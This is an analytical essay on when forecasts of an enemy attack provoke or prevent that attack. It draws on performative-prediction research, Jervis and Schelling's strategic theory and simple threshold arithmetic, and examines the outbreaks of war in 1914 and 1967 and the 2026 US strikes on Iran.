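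Their model is meant for cases such as navigation apps and banks, and it assumes that every player knows the others' predictors. They defend this assumption by arguing that firms in effect announce their predictors when they use them. Rival intelligence services do not announce theirs, so when A sees B's troops move, it has to guess what forecast prompted the move and how B's analysts arrived at it.

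Updating forecasts too quickly can also cause problems. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied several decision makers predicting the same outcome, and proved that if they update too boldly, the system can go from stable to unstable to mathematically chaotic. In some settings, updating more cautiously restores stability. This is a reason to worry about warning software that responds quickly to every new report, although the result comes from an abstract model and simulations, and nobody has shown that a real pair of states behaves this way.

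### Accurate and harmful

Even a stable, perfectly calibrated forecast may be a bad one. In an extreme example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, an event's probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is one half or less, and one point lower if it is more than one half. A forecaster who randomizes between one half and slightly above it passes essentially every possible test of calibration. Yet those forecasts are no better than a coin toss and have the largest average squared error of any forecast. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen only 1 percent of the time, so it would nearly always be right.

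In that example the forecaster only loses information, but in medicine the same effect can lead to deaths. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 publications, describes models that estimate a patient's risk of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and provide only supportive care, after which the patient dies. Even if some of these patients would have lived with treatment, the hospital's records will show that the model's predictions were correct, and retraining on those records will raise its estimates for similar patients. The review also describes the opposite case, in which a model predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. If staff respond by giving those patients more follow-up care, some of them stay well, and the model appears less accurate because its predictions helped prevent readmissions.

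Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data seen there never give a forecaster reason to change the forecast. They add that a predictor can achieve a low error either by learning the world as it is or by making it easier to predict. A warning agency could therefore do well by foreseeing wars or by helping to cause predictable ones. In the provocation example, a forecast of 0.1 has an average squared error of 0.09 and a forecast of 0.6 has one of 0.24, so scoring by accuracy happens to favor peace. But if mobilizing made an attack 95 percent likely, a forecast of 0.95 would have an error of less than 0.05, and the forecasters whose number led to war would get the better score. They would not need to intend this, since software that started anywhere above the threshold and kept retraining on the results would reach that forecast by itself.

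## When does preparing for a predicted attack provoke it, and when does it prevent it?

The mobilization examples so far assumed that A's move would either provoke or deter B. International relations scholars have argued since at least the 1970s about which effect a real state should expect. Their work is mostly theory, illustrated with historical cases.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described how many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even when all of them only want to keep what they have. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but governments rarely have an option like that. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also raid Germany's coast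 and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that it could open the way to a conquest of Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was only half right, because although Germany did build its fleet against Britain, the British often overlooked how exposed German trade already was to their own navy.

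A government can enter a security dilemma without considering that both sides could hold back. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered railroad building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. A British line alone would help Britain, a Russian line alone would help Russia, and two lines would cancel each other out at considerable expense. The memorandum favored building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

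Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether an observer can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense. If attacking is easier and the preparations look alike, even a peaceful state does best by behaving like an aggressor. He called this world "doubly dangerous" and thought Europe before 1914 came close to it. In most periods, he thought, defending has been easier but the preparations have been hard to tell apart. This is a particular problem for forecasters, who usually infer a rival's plans from its preparations, because that only works if peaceful states and aggressors prepare differently.

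### What the spiral and deterrence models assume

Jervis set out two opposing accounts of how threats work in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and restated them in *War and Misperception* (1988). One of them, the spiral model, assumes that the rival is mainly afraid. Each side wrongly sees the other as a menace, relies on threats to keep the peace, and so confirms the other's fears. If state A's analysts warn of an attack and A responds with threats and troop movements, the rival becomes more hostile and the warning tends to fulfill itself.

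The deterrence model assumes a rival that wants more than it has and will attack if it thinks others won't fight. Such a rival sees concessions as weakness. A warning that leads A to prepare visibly tends to prevent the predicted attack, because the rival sees that an attack is no longer worthwhile. The danger is greater when A's leaders ignore the warning or respond by offering a compromise.

MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* describes opposite mistakes that leaders make. In the spiral model, they punish a rival expecting better behavior, but the rival behaves worse. In the deterrence model, they make concessions that they expect to improve the rival's behavior, and these also make it worse. The rival then makes its own mistake by disbelieving the threats that the disappointed appeaser finally makes.

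Jervis thought that people who argue over the spiral and deterrence models are mostly arguing about what a particular state wants, not about competing theories of war. One could sensibly apply the spiral model to one neighbor and the deterrence model to another. The handout adds the complication that some aggressors don't know they are aggressors. They forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it and feel wronged when others resist. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows what it is doing, because it is probing to see whether anyone has noticed.

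Jervis nicknamed the spiral and deterrence models the World War I and World War II models, but warned that neither war fits its model well. He thought that judgments of intentions before 1914 may have been generally accurate, and that war with Hitler would have come even if both sides had understood each other perfectly.

### Why the same events seem to confirm both

Suppose that A's analysts forecast an attack and A mobilizes. Whatever B does next, a believer in either model can explain it.

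| What B does | Explanation in the spiral model | Explanation in the deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilizes too | A has frightened it | It was preparing to attack all along |
| Nothing | It never meant to attack | A's firmness stopped it |
| Attacks | A provoked it | A moved too late or too weakly |
| Offers talks | It wanted security from the start | It is backing down under pressure |

US Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way twice. In 1949 he told the Senate that only an aggressor had cause to fear the new NATO treaty, quoting the Bible's line that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis pointed out that this logic makes any objection to the treaty evidence of guilt. In 1950, as American troops advanced toward the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United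 States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, Jervis wrote, American leaders concluded that it must have been hostile all along. A believer in the spiral model would conclude instead that China intervened because it felt threatened by the American advance.

States also make the opposite error and mistake aggression for fear. In the 1930s many in Britain thought that German hostility came from a fear of encirclement, and before the 1973 war Israeli officials thought that Egypt feared an Israeli attack. Jervis considered such cases rare and believed that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he based this judgment on well-known cases rather than a count. He also admitted that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so they know little about how accurately states on good terms see each other.

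A long exchange of escalating threats before a war does not show that the threats caused it. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, but Jervis argued that the threats mostly revealed an existing conflict. Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to letting Japan keep it. Historians have had the same argument about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet claimed that nobody wanted it and that France and Britain blundered into it while trying to settle a minor quarrel. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America had been at stake from the start.

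Open archives may not end such disputes, since Jervis thought that a state's intentions can be impossible to establish even with every record available. Probabilities make the disputes even harder to settle, because leaders' estimate that a rival was probably aggressive may have been reasonable even if it later turns out that the rival was not.

### The burglar downstairs

A state may have a reason to attack even if neither side wants a war and neither has misjudged the other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar thinks so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear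 of surprise attack.

Suppose a state loses nothing in peace, 40 in a war it starts by striking first, and 100 in a war in which it is struck first. Then *a* is 40 and *w*, the extra loss from being struck first, is 60. By the earlier rule, *a*/(*a* + *w*), striking first has the lower expected loss once the state puts the chance of attack above 0.4. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960).

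A's analysts put the chance of an attack by B at 0.1, and A's leaders wait, with an expected loss of 10. Then a new warning raises the estimate to 0.45. The expected loss from waiting rises to 45, so the leaders strike.

B's leaders face the same costs, and they know that A strikes on warnings like this. Suppose they think A will certainly attack if it has such a warning, and will attack with a probability of 0.1 if it doesn't. They will then prefer to strike once they think it more than one-third likely that A has the warning. Signs that A is alarmed therefore give them a new reason to attack, which makes A's forecast of 0.45 too low.

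If the loss from striking first is 90 instead of 40, the threshold for striking rises to 0.9. The same warning of 0.45 no longer justifies a strike, because the expected loss from waiting is half the loss from striking. B's leaders can work this out too, so they have no reason to panic when they learn of the warning. Only the advantage of striking first has changed, while the forecast, the analysts and the rival's intentions are the same.

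This arithmetic leaves a great deal out:

- Striking costs 40 here even if B is already on its way. If meeting an attack halfway costs 70, the threshold rises to 0.57, and a forecast of 0.45 no longer starts a war.
- The leaders can only strike or wait. Real ones can also disperse their aircraft, call the other side, or wait a day for better information.
- The leaders mind a certain loss of 40 exactly as much as a 40 percent chance of losing 100. Experiments that Jervis cites suggest otherwise. Most people would rather take a 20 percent chance of losing $55 than lose $10 for certain. Leaders who felt this way might wait even at 0.45. But Jervis also thought that leaders who saw war as nearly certain might grasp at a first strike if it offered even a small chance of escaping unharmed.
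- Peace costs nothing, so neither side has anything to gain from war. That rules out the rival in the deterrence model.

### Can fear feed on itself?

Schelling tried to prove that small suspicions grow as each side worries about the other's worries, as the burglar story suggests, but he found that between calculating players they generally do not. In his model, each side has a known chance of attacking because of a mistake or an irrational leader. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. If both sides have a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to hold back, each knowing that the other will make the same choice. If either chance goes above 0.5, both attack. Fear therefore either makes war certain or adds nothing to the original risk.

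Gradual escalation returns if the players are nervous and each becomes a little more likely to shoot as the other does. Schelling thought that a warning system could have the same effect on calm governments. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. With a given budget, its operators can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. When the danger of attack seems to grow, a sensible government tells its operators to accept weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to retaliate after a false alarm, which puts its rival in more danger, so the rival accepts weaker evidence too. This could explain the coefficient *c* in the earlier example of two states that forecast each other's attacks.

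The two governments end up worse off than if both had kept stricter standards. Schelling showed that if they are equally likely to attack deliberately, and must have identical systems, they would do best to have no warning systems. He did not recommend this, and noted that the result does not hold if a surprise attack offers too great an advantage. An agreement on stricter standards is hard to enforce, because nobody can inspect how long a rival's officers will wait to be sure. He suggested that a rich state might do better to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system. This can also backfire, since some improvements tempt governments to accept more false alarms. Schelling reached these conclusions mathematically and did not test them on any real warning system.

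### What a preparation does to the rival's threshold

So far A has only struck or waited. If it prepares instead, it changes B's losses as well as B's fears. Suppose B is a frightened state with the losses above. The numbers for each preparation are again invented.

| What A does | B's cost if B strikes first | B's cost if A strikes first | B's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
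| Puts its bombers in hardened shelters | 70 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Masses divisions on the border | 60 | 150 | 0.40 |
| Moves unprotected missiles within range of B | 42 | 160 | 0.26 |

Suppose each of these preparations alarms B and raises its estimate of an attack by A from 0.1 to 0.3. The shelters also raise B's threshold to 0.7, which more than offsets the alarm. Massing divisions leaves B's threshold unchanged, so B moves closer to attacking. With the missiles, B's estimate exceeds its threshold, so B attacks. A preparation makes a frightened rival more likely to attack if it raises the rival's estimate of an attack by more than it raises the rival's threshold.

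In 1960, the US was considering medium-range missiles for Europe. Ellsberg argued that a surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would add little to the damage the Soviet Union would suffer in retaliation. They would do much more to strengthen an American first strike, which would lower the Soviet threshold for striking first and give Soviet leaders more reason to expect an attack. He preferred weapons that could survive an attack without making an American first strike much more effective, such as missiles on submarines. He warned that with a low threshold, an attack could look rational in response to the ambiguous alarms that any warning system sometimes produces.

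The same arithmetic applies to a greedy rival. Suppose that B would gain 10 from a surprise attack on an unprepared A. B will attack even if it is certain that A is harmless, so A's restraint won't prevent the attack. If A shelters its bombers, and that again adds 30 to the cost of striking first, B would lose 20 by attacking. It would then prefer peace unless it put the chance of an attack by A above 0.2. Massing divisions would add only 20 to that cost and would also threaten B with more damage, so the threshold would be only about 0.07. A greedy rival that is also nervous might then attack anyway, so deterring it takes some reassurance as well as strength.

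### When hostility invites restraint

A frightened state in Schelling's situation answers hostility with hostility. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but who will each run after a rabbit if they expect the others to. Both sides want peace most, and each attacks only if it expects the other to. In the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head toward each other, a collision is the worst outcome for both. If two states claim the same island, and a war would harm each of them far more than losing the island, a state that is sure its rival will fight does better to give way. As Jervis noted, each state then tries to convince the other that it will stand firm.

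A forecast that B will be hostile therefore has opposite effects in a stag hunt and in chicken. In a stag hunt, it gives A a reason to be hostile, which gives B a reason to be hostile too, so the forecast tends to fulfill itself. In chicken, it gives A a reason to back down. A forecast that both sides will fight tends to prevent the fight, provided that both sides believe it and still have time to back down.

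In their 2004 paper *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model states that don't know exactly how hostile their rivals are. Nearly all would prefer that nobody armed, but a few would arm whatever happened. Under some conditions every state arms, because each fears that its rival is one of those few, or that its rival will arm out of the same fear. If states that would always arm are rare enough, talks before the decision can make an arms race very unlikely.

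Their 2012 paper, *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, adds an extremist who can send a public message. In a stag hunt, an extremist who wants conflict can send an alarming message that makes both sides more aggressive. In chicken, that extremist can achieve nothing, but an extremist who wants peace can send a message that makes one side more aggressive and the other more yielding. Schelling had raised a similar worry, which he credited to Arthur Lee Burns, that a mischievous third party might start a war between two others with an act they could not trace. A leaked or planted forecast might serve the same purpose.

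In their 2010 paper *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel asked whether weapons keep the peace when fear is a motive for war. If both sides assess the situation identically, more weapons always deter. If their assessments differ slightly, adding weapons can make peace harder to keep over some range, because weapons make war more damaging but can also make being attacked first worse.

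A standard argument about games with private information shows why small differences matter so much. Each state has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the losses it would suffer by striking first, and it strikes if that estimate is below some cutoff. A state whose estimate is at the cutoff thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it puts the chance that the rival will strike at one half. Striking and waiting must also look equally bad to this state, since otherwise the cutoff would be somewhere else. If being struck first means a loss of 100, waiting has an expected loss of 50, so the cutoff is 50. If the loss from striking first is 40, both states strike, even if each is almost sure that the other wants peace. If it is 90, both wait. The argument assumes that at some extreme estimates a state would do better to strike whatever its rival did. It also assumes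 that the states reason about each other without limit, which real cabinets don't do.

In his 2000 paper *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that states that want only security must make some sacrifice to convince each other of it. Suppose a peaceful state loses 5 points by pulling bridging equipment back from the border and gains 10 from having a calmer neighbor. A state that plans to invade would lose 30, because the withdrawal would spoil the invasion. Only the peaceful state will withdraw the equipment, so the neighbor can tell from the withdrawal, as it could not from a speech, that the state is peaceful. Such gestures work best before a crisis, while a state can still take the risk.

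### Four things to check when a forecast predicts an attack

These arguments suggest some conditions under which a forecast of attack tends to bring about or prevent the attack. Nobody has tested them together against a representative set of crises.

| Condition | Forecast tends to fulfill itself if | Forecast tends to defeat itself if | How visible in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-strike advantage | Going first is much better than going second | Forces on both sides can survive an attack | Partly |
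| Preparations | They help an attack and are hard to undo | They protect, and the rival can see that | Mostly, for A's own |
| Access to the warning | The rival suspects that A is close to striking | The rival knows that it has lost surprise | Poorly |
| The rival's aims | It is mainly afraid | It wants gains, but not at any price | Hardly at all |

Analysts can count shelters and estimate how many missiles would survive an attack, but leaders act on their beliefs about the advantage of striking first, which can be badly wrong. Jervis wrote that in 1914 Europe's armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. The navies knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made attack hopeless, so they prepared to defend. The contrast fits the theory that such beliefs create pressure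 to strike first, although Jervis later doubted that this pressure was either necessary or sufficient for the war, since Germany might have fought anyway for fear of growing weaker. Mistaken beliefs can also reduce the danger. Jervis thought that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if governments had understood how vulnerable their bombers were.

A's leaders know what preparations they have ordered, but not how those preparations look to the other side. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Jervis's clearer examples of defense include fixed fortifications and Russia's choice of a wider railroad gauge than its neighbors had, which would slow an invasion in either direction. He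 also listed warning systems. The radar is defensive, but Schelling's seagull example suggests that the orders that go with it are less clearly so.

Preparations that A can easily reverse leave both sides time to think. Keeping troops at the border is expensive, so A's leaders will soon have to use them or send them home. But a gesture of peace is less convincing if A can reverse it overnight.

A should not always share its warning with B, because the effect depends on the threshold for striking first. If B is planning a surprise attack, learning that A knows about the plan may be enough to stop it. If B is frightened and striking first has a large advantage, B will conclude that A is about to strike when it hears that A puts the chance of attack at 0.45. When the threshold is 0.9, and both sides know it, sharing the same figure does no harm and may calm B.

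A also can't be sure what B has understood. Shortly before the Spanish-American War, President William McKinley gave a speech containing what he thought was a strong warning that the United States might intervene in Cuba. The Spanish were mainly worried about American aid to the Cuban rebels, so they concentrated on other parts of the speech and passed quickly over the warning. Nikita Khrushchev was more direct during the Cuban missile crisis. He assured John F. Kennedy that Soviet leaders understood they could not successfully attack the United States. His message described the Soviet Union's incentives as well as its good intentions, and Kennedy could check only the incentives for himself.

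The rival's aims matter a great deal and are the hardest condition to observe. According to *When Is Deterrence Necessary* (Schaub 2009), American estimates of hostile intent during the Cold War rested on analysis of what the adversary could do, combined with worst-case scenarios. A forecaster who works this way will find an aggressor wherever there is a strong army. Shortly after the Second World War, the United States simply asked Joseph Stalin what he wanted, and British officials had often discussed asking Hitler the same. The historian Robert Seton-Watson thought that during a crisis in the 1870s, the most anti-Russian member of the British cabinet would have felt reassured if he could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But Jervis observed that if the Russians had known the British were reading the telegrams, they could have used them to deceive.

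A's leaders can rarely tell in time whether a rival is greedy or frightened, so Jervis advised choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if they guess wrong. Sheltering the bombers is one such policy, because it makes attack less attractive to a greedy rival and barely threatens a frightened one. The approach has limits, especially for a state that has promised to defend others. Between the world wars, France could protect its allies in Eastern Europe only by being able to attack Germany, and forts on its own border would not have protected them.

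## Have intelligence estimates set off wars?

Estimates of what a rival was about to do played some part in the outbreak of the First World War and of the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. According to the US secretary of state, they also played a part in the American attack on Iran in February 2026. Historians still disagree about 1914, though they have had most of the archives for decades. The evidence for 2026 consists of official statements and press reports from the first days of the war.

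### July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb shot the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, Austria-Hungary decided to punish Serbia, and Germany promised its support. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia.

The most important military estimates were about time. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its war plan relied on Russia needing about six weeks to put its full army in the field. Germany would leave its eastern border thinly defended, defeat France, and then turn east. The Russians knew that Germany could mobilize faster, so they wanted a head start, and each day they gained would leave Germany one less day to defeat France.

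| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Russia decides on secret preparations short of mobilization |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | The czar approves general mobilization, withdraws the order that evening, and mobilizes against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July | The czar orders general mobilization after all |
| 31 July | Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop; Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization |
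| 1 August | Germany and France mobilize, and Germany declares war on Russia |

One of the main disputes among the historians and political scientists in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) is how much Russia's military preparations in July 1914 mattered. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the Russians knew their first measures might provoke Germany, since otherwise they would have had no reason to hide them. A Russian document of 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy during such preparations. On 30 July the French urged Russia to say that it was slowing its preparations while continuing them.

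The Germans found out about Russia's preparations anyway. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, wrote that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable". He could be right about this without knowing whether Russia meant to attack, because the preparations made waiting more dangerous for Germany even if their only purpose was to protect Russia.

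Germany's civilian leaders were relying on a much more comforting forecast, that Russia would back down. One senior Foreign Office official was counting on Russia's fondness for bluffing. So they kept encouraging Austria. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg gave this up only on 29 July, when he learned that Russia was mobilizing against Austria. At three o'clock the next morning he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. By then Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, was offering to get Austria nearly everything it wanted from Serbia. Russia ordered general mobilization before either effort could succeed.

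Van Evera (1984) is the best-known defense of the view that beliefs about mobilization and attack caused the First World War. Jervis described the same mistaken faith in attacking first, and Van Evera adds that it grew even as new weapons and railroads increased the defender's advantage. The result was what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, with each side afraid that the other would mobilize first by rail.

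The German historian Fritz Fischer thought Russia's mobilization hardly mattered because Germany would have gone to war anyway. In his account, German leaders delayed their own mobilization only so they could blame Russia. They also feared that Russia would be too strong to fight by 1917. The political scientist Dale Copeland reaches a similar conclusion by asking what each government wanted. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, and that France and Russia mobilized because they correctly expected a German attack within days. If he is right, the order in which the countries mobilized matters little, and the French and Russian forecast was one of the accurate warnings that did not change the outcome.

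Trachtenberg replies that Fischer left out the secret Russian measures, and so made the German generals look impatient to start a war when they were largely reacting to what they had learned. But he also does not accept that the timetables took control from the politicians, since the Russian ministers knew the risks and took them. He is astonished at how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement that would satisfy Austria and leave Serbia independent.

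It is hard to say what would have happened if Russia had waited, because its preparations alarmed Moltke but also persuaded Bethmann that Russia was serious, which is why he finally pressed Austria to negotiate. Without them, he would have had little reason to change course, and Austria would probably have gone on to crush Serbia. Trachtenberg largely accepts that the general mobilization cut short talks that might have succeeded, but he points out that only the danger of war had made anyone interested in talking. If Germany really preferred a settlement, Russia might have kept the peace by stopping at partial mobilization for another week. Historians are no closer to agreeing on whether Germany did than they were in the 1920s.

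Estimates of mobilization times almost certainly affected when the First World War began, and they gave the generals their best argument for acting quickly. The claim that they caused a war nobody wanted is much weaker. Germany's forecast that Russia was bluffing may have done as much harm as any warning, since it led Germany to encourage Austria until it was nearly too late to stop.

### May and June 1967

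The 1967 war began with a false report. According to Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, Soviet intelligence reports of an imminent Israeli attack on Syria reached Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser between 9 and 13 May. The reports were believable because Israel and Syria had been fighting along their border, and on 7 April Israel had shot down six Syrian aircraft. Nasser sent his chief of staff, General Mohamed Fawzi, to Syria to check, and Fawzi found no sign of an Israeli buildup.

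By then Egyptian troops were already moving into the Sinai peninsula, toward Israel, and Egypt did not call them back. On 16 May it asked the United Nations to withdraw the peacekeeping force that separated the two countries, and within a week it had 50,000 to 80,000 soldiers in Sinai. On 22 May it closed the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, to Israeli ships and strategic cargo.

Israel had to make its own forecast from what it could see of Egypt's army. It ordered a partial mobilization on 16 May and a full one on 19 May. Some of its leaders thought Egypt might launch a surprise attack on the nuclear reactor at Dimona. On 30 May Jordan joined the defense pact between Egypt and Syria. In its decision to strike, the Israeli cabinet stated that the three countries' armies were "deployed for a multi-front attack that threatens Israel's existence". On 5 June Israel's air force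 destroyed about 80 percent of their warplanes on the ground.

A CIA appraisal from the time described Egypt's positions in Sinai as defensive, and Kurtulus notes that Egypt's strongest striking force, the Fourth Armored Division, was dug in behind the mountain passes, well back from the border. He knows of only one historian, Michael Oren, who reports that Egypt decided to attack in late May, before Soviet pressure supposedly stopped it. The historian Roland Popp rejects that account, and Kurtulus finds him convincing.

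Kurtulus argues that Israel's 1967 attack was not pre-emptive. For an attack to count as pre-emptive, he requires an acute crisis with forces on high alert, a rough balance of offensive strength, and offensive weapons on both sides that a first strike could destroy. In his view, the balance existed, but Israel's aircraft were not vulnerable to an Arab attack. The crisis had also eased after 23 May, when the Israeli cabinet put off military action. Egypt's buildup had practically stopped, the United States was trying to organize a convoy through the strait, and Egypt's vice president was due in Washington on 7 June. Kurtulus calls a war unintentional if a government starts it because it wrongly believes that an attack is coming.

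His definition leaves out what Israel's leaders believed, which is what matters for a forecast's effect. Betts (2003), in *A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities*, defends their judgment, arguing that the closing of the strait and the Arab leaders' speeches made the circumstantial evidence of a coming attack "as good as such evidence ever gets". Israel was small enough for an Arab offensive to cut it apart. It could match the Arab armies only by calling up its reserves, and it could not keep them away from their civilian jobs for long without wrecking the economy, so waiting for diplomacy did more harm each day. Fear of attack was not Israel's only reason for war. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol said afterward that he would have urged the cabinet to fight earlier if Washington had not warned him against it and promised to help reopen the strait.

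In May, Soviet reports predicted that Israel would attack Syria. On 5 June Israel bombed Syrian air bases, and by the end of the week it had taken the Golan Heights. This case fits Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy more closely than any other here. Without the reports, Egypt would probably not have sent its army into Sinai that May, and Israel would have had no reason to mobilize.

This is an imperfect example of a forecast causing a war, because Fawzi's visit gave Nasser good reason to doubt the reports a week before he closed the strait, and closing it did nothing to protect Syria from an attack across its own border. The false forecast explains how the crisis started, but Nasser's decision to push on with it explains much more of why it ended in war. Israel and Syria were also clashing so often that it is hard to rule out a similar crisis arising later from a different border incident.

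### Rubio's account of the strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran while American and Iranian negotiators were still discussing a nuclear agreement. An Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against American bases and several Gulf states.

Two days later the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told reporters why the United States had acted when it did. According to ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026), he said Washington knew that Israel was going to attack and that Iran would respond by attacking American forces. Iran's response would be automatic, he said, because the orders "had been delegated down to the field commanders". He added that Iran had already moved missiles into position, and that the United States would have suffered more casualties if it had waited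 to be hit.

This is an unusual kind of pre-emption because Rubio was not claiming that Iran planned to start a war. He was claiming that Israel, an American ally, was about to attack Iran, and that if it did, Iran would retaliate against American forces.

Rubio had some evidence for the second part. OPB's *Iran accuses Trump of 'big lies' ahead of Geneva talks* (2026) reports that before the strikes Iran had declared it would treat every US base in the Middle East as a legitimate target. The US Navy took the risk seriously enough to send the ships it usually keeps docked in Bahrain out to sea, as it had before Iran's attack on a US base in Qatar in June 2025. This protected the ships, but an Iranian analyst could easily have read it as a sign that the Americans were about to strike, because the Navy had also done it shortly before the last round of fighting.

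The events of June 2025 also give reason for doubt. Israel bombed Iran for more than a week that month, and Iran attacked the base in Qatar only after the United States joined in and bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Rubio's point about delegated orders may answer this, if Iran had changed its plans since then. Iran's quick retaliation, which he offered as proof that he had been right, is poor proof because the United States had also attacked Iran by then, and nobody can now observe what Iran would have done if Israel had attacked alone.

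The first step in Rubio's argument is weaker still, because it treated Israel's attack as something the United States could foresee but not prevent. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* reports Israeli officials as saying that their prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been urging President Donald Trump to strike since December, but would have postponed the attack if Trump had preferred to keep negotiating. Suppose that Iran would hit American forces nine times in ten if Israel attacked by itself. If Israel was certain to attack, the risk to those forces was 90 percent, and there was a serious military case for striking first. If Israel would defy an American refusal only one time in ten, refusing would have cut the risk from this source to 9 percent. These probabilities are invented, but both calculations assume the same Iranian response, and they differ only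 because the second counts Washington's influence over Israel.

If Iran had delegated its orders to retaliate, it probably did so because it expected to lose its leaders in the first strike. A threat of automatic retaliation should discourage a government that can choose whether an attack happens, but a government that believes the attack is coming anyway will try to destroy the missiles before anyone can fire them. By Rubio's account, Iran's threat had this second effect.

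According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that the United States had "entered a war of choice on behalf of Israel" and that there had never been any Iranian threat. Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, called his country's attack pre-emptive.

Other American officials gave different reasons for the strikes. They first told reporters that Iran had been preparing to attack US forces in the region, but Axios reported that no intelligence supported this and that Iran was preparing only to retaliate. Officials later said Trump had ordered the strikes because he thought Iran was negotiating in bad faith and because he wanted to destroy its offensive forces regardless of what Israel did. Rubio himself said the operation had to happen "no matter what". AFP's *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran* (2026) reports that he said the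 objective was to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and navy, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Israeli strike on Khamenei had followed intelligence that Iran's leaders were meeting.

If Rubio meant all of this, the forecast of retaliation determined only the timing of an attack that the administration had other reasons to make. If he said "no matter what" to calm critics who thought Israel had dragged the United States into war, the forecast may have mattered more. Officials have strong motives for giving either version, and the public record of those first days doesn't show which is true. None of these accounts attributes the forecast to a machine, whatever use the US military made of AI in this war.

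### Reiter's three wars

Three cases chosen because they seem to fit the pattern cannot show how common it is. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter reviewed the wars between states since 1816, looking for those in which the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. He found three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. A standard list has 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, so three would be about 4 percent.

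Reiter's explanation, as RAND summarizes it, is that when leaders see that both sides have a reason to strike first, they recognize the danger and turn to diplomacy to avoid a war they do not want. Betts adds that governments hold back because they can rarely tell whether a rival's mobilization is aggressive or defensive. The same uncertainty drives the spiral model, but apparently it more often leads governments to wait than to attack.

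Even Reiter's three cases are open to challenge. RAND notes that the political scientist Scott Sagan and others doubt that 1914 belongs on the list, because they think the great powers fought to keep their commitments to allies. Kurtulus would remove 1967. Betts accepts the Chinese case as pre-emption but thinks the fear behind it was mistaken, since American forces would almost certainly have stopped at the Chinese border. A strict reader could reduce Reiter's count to one or none.

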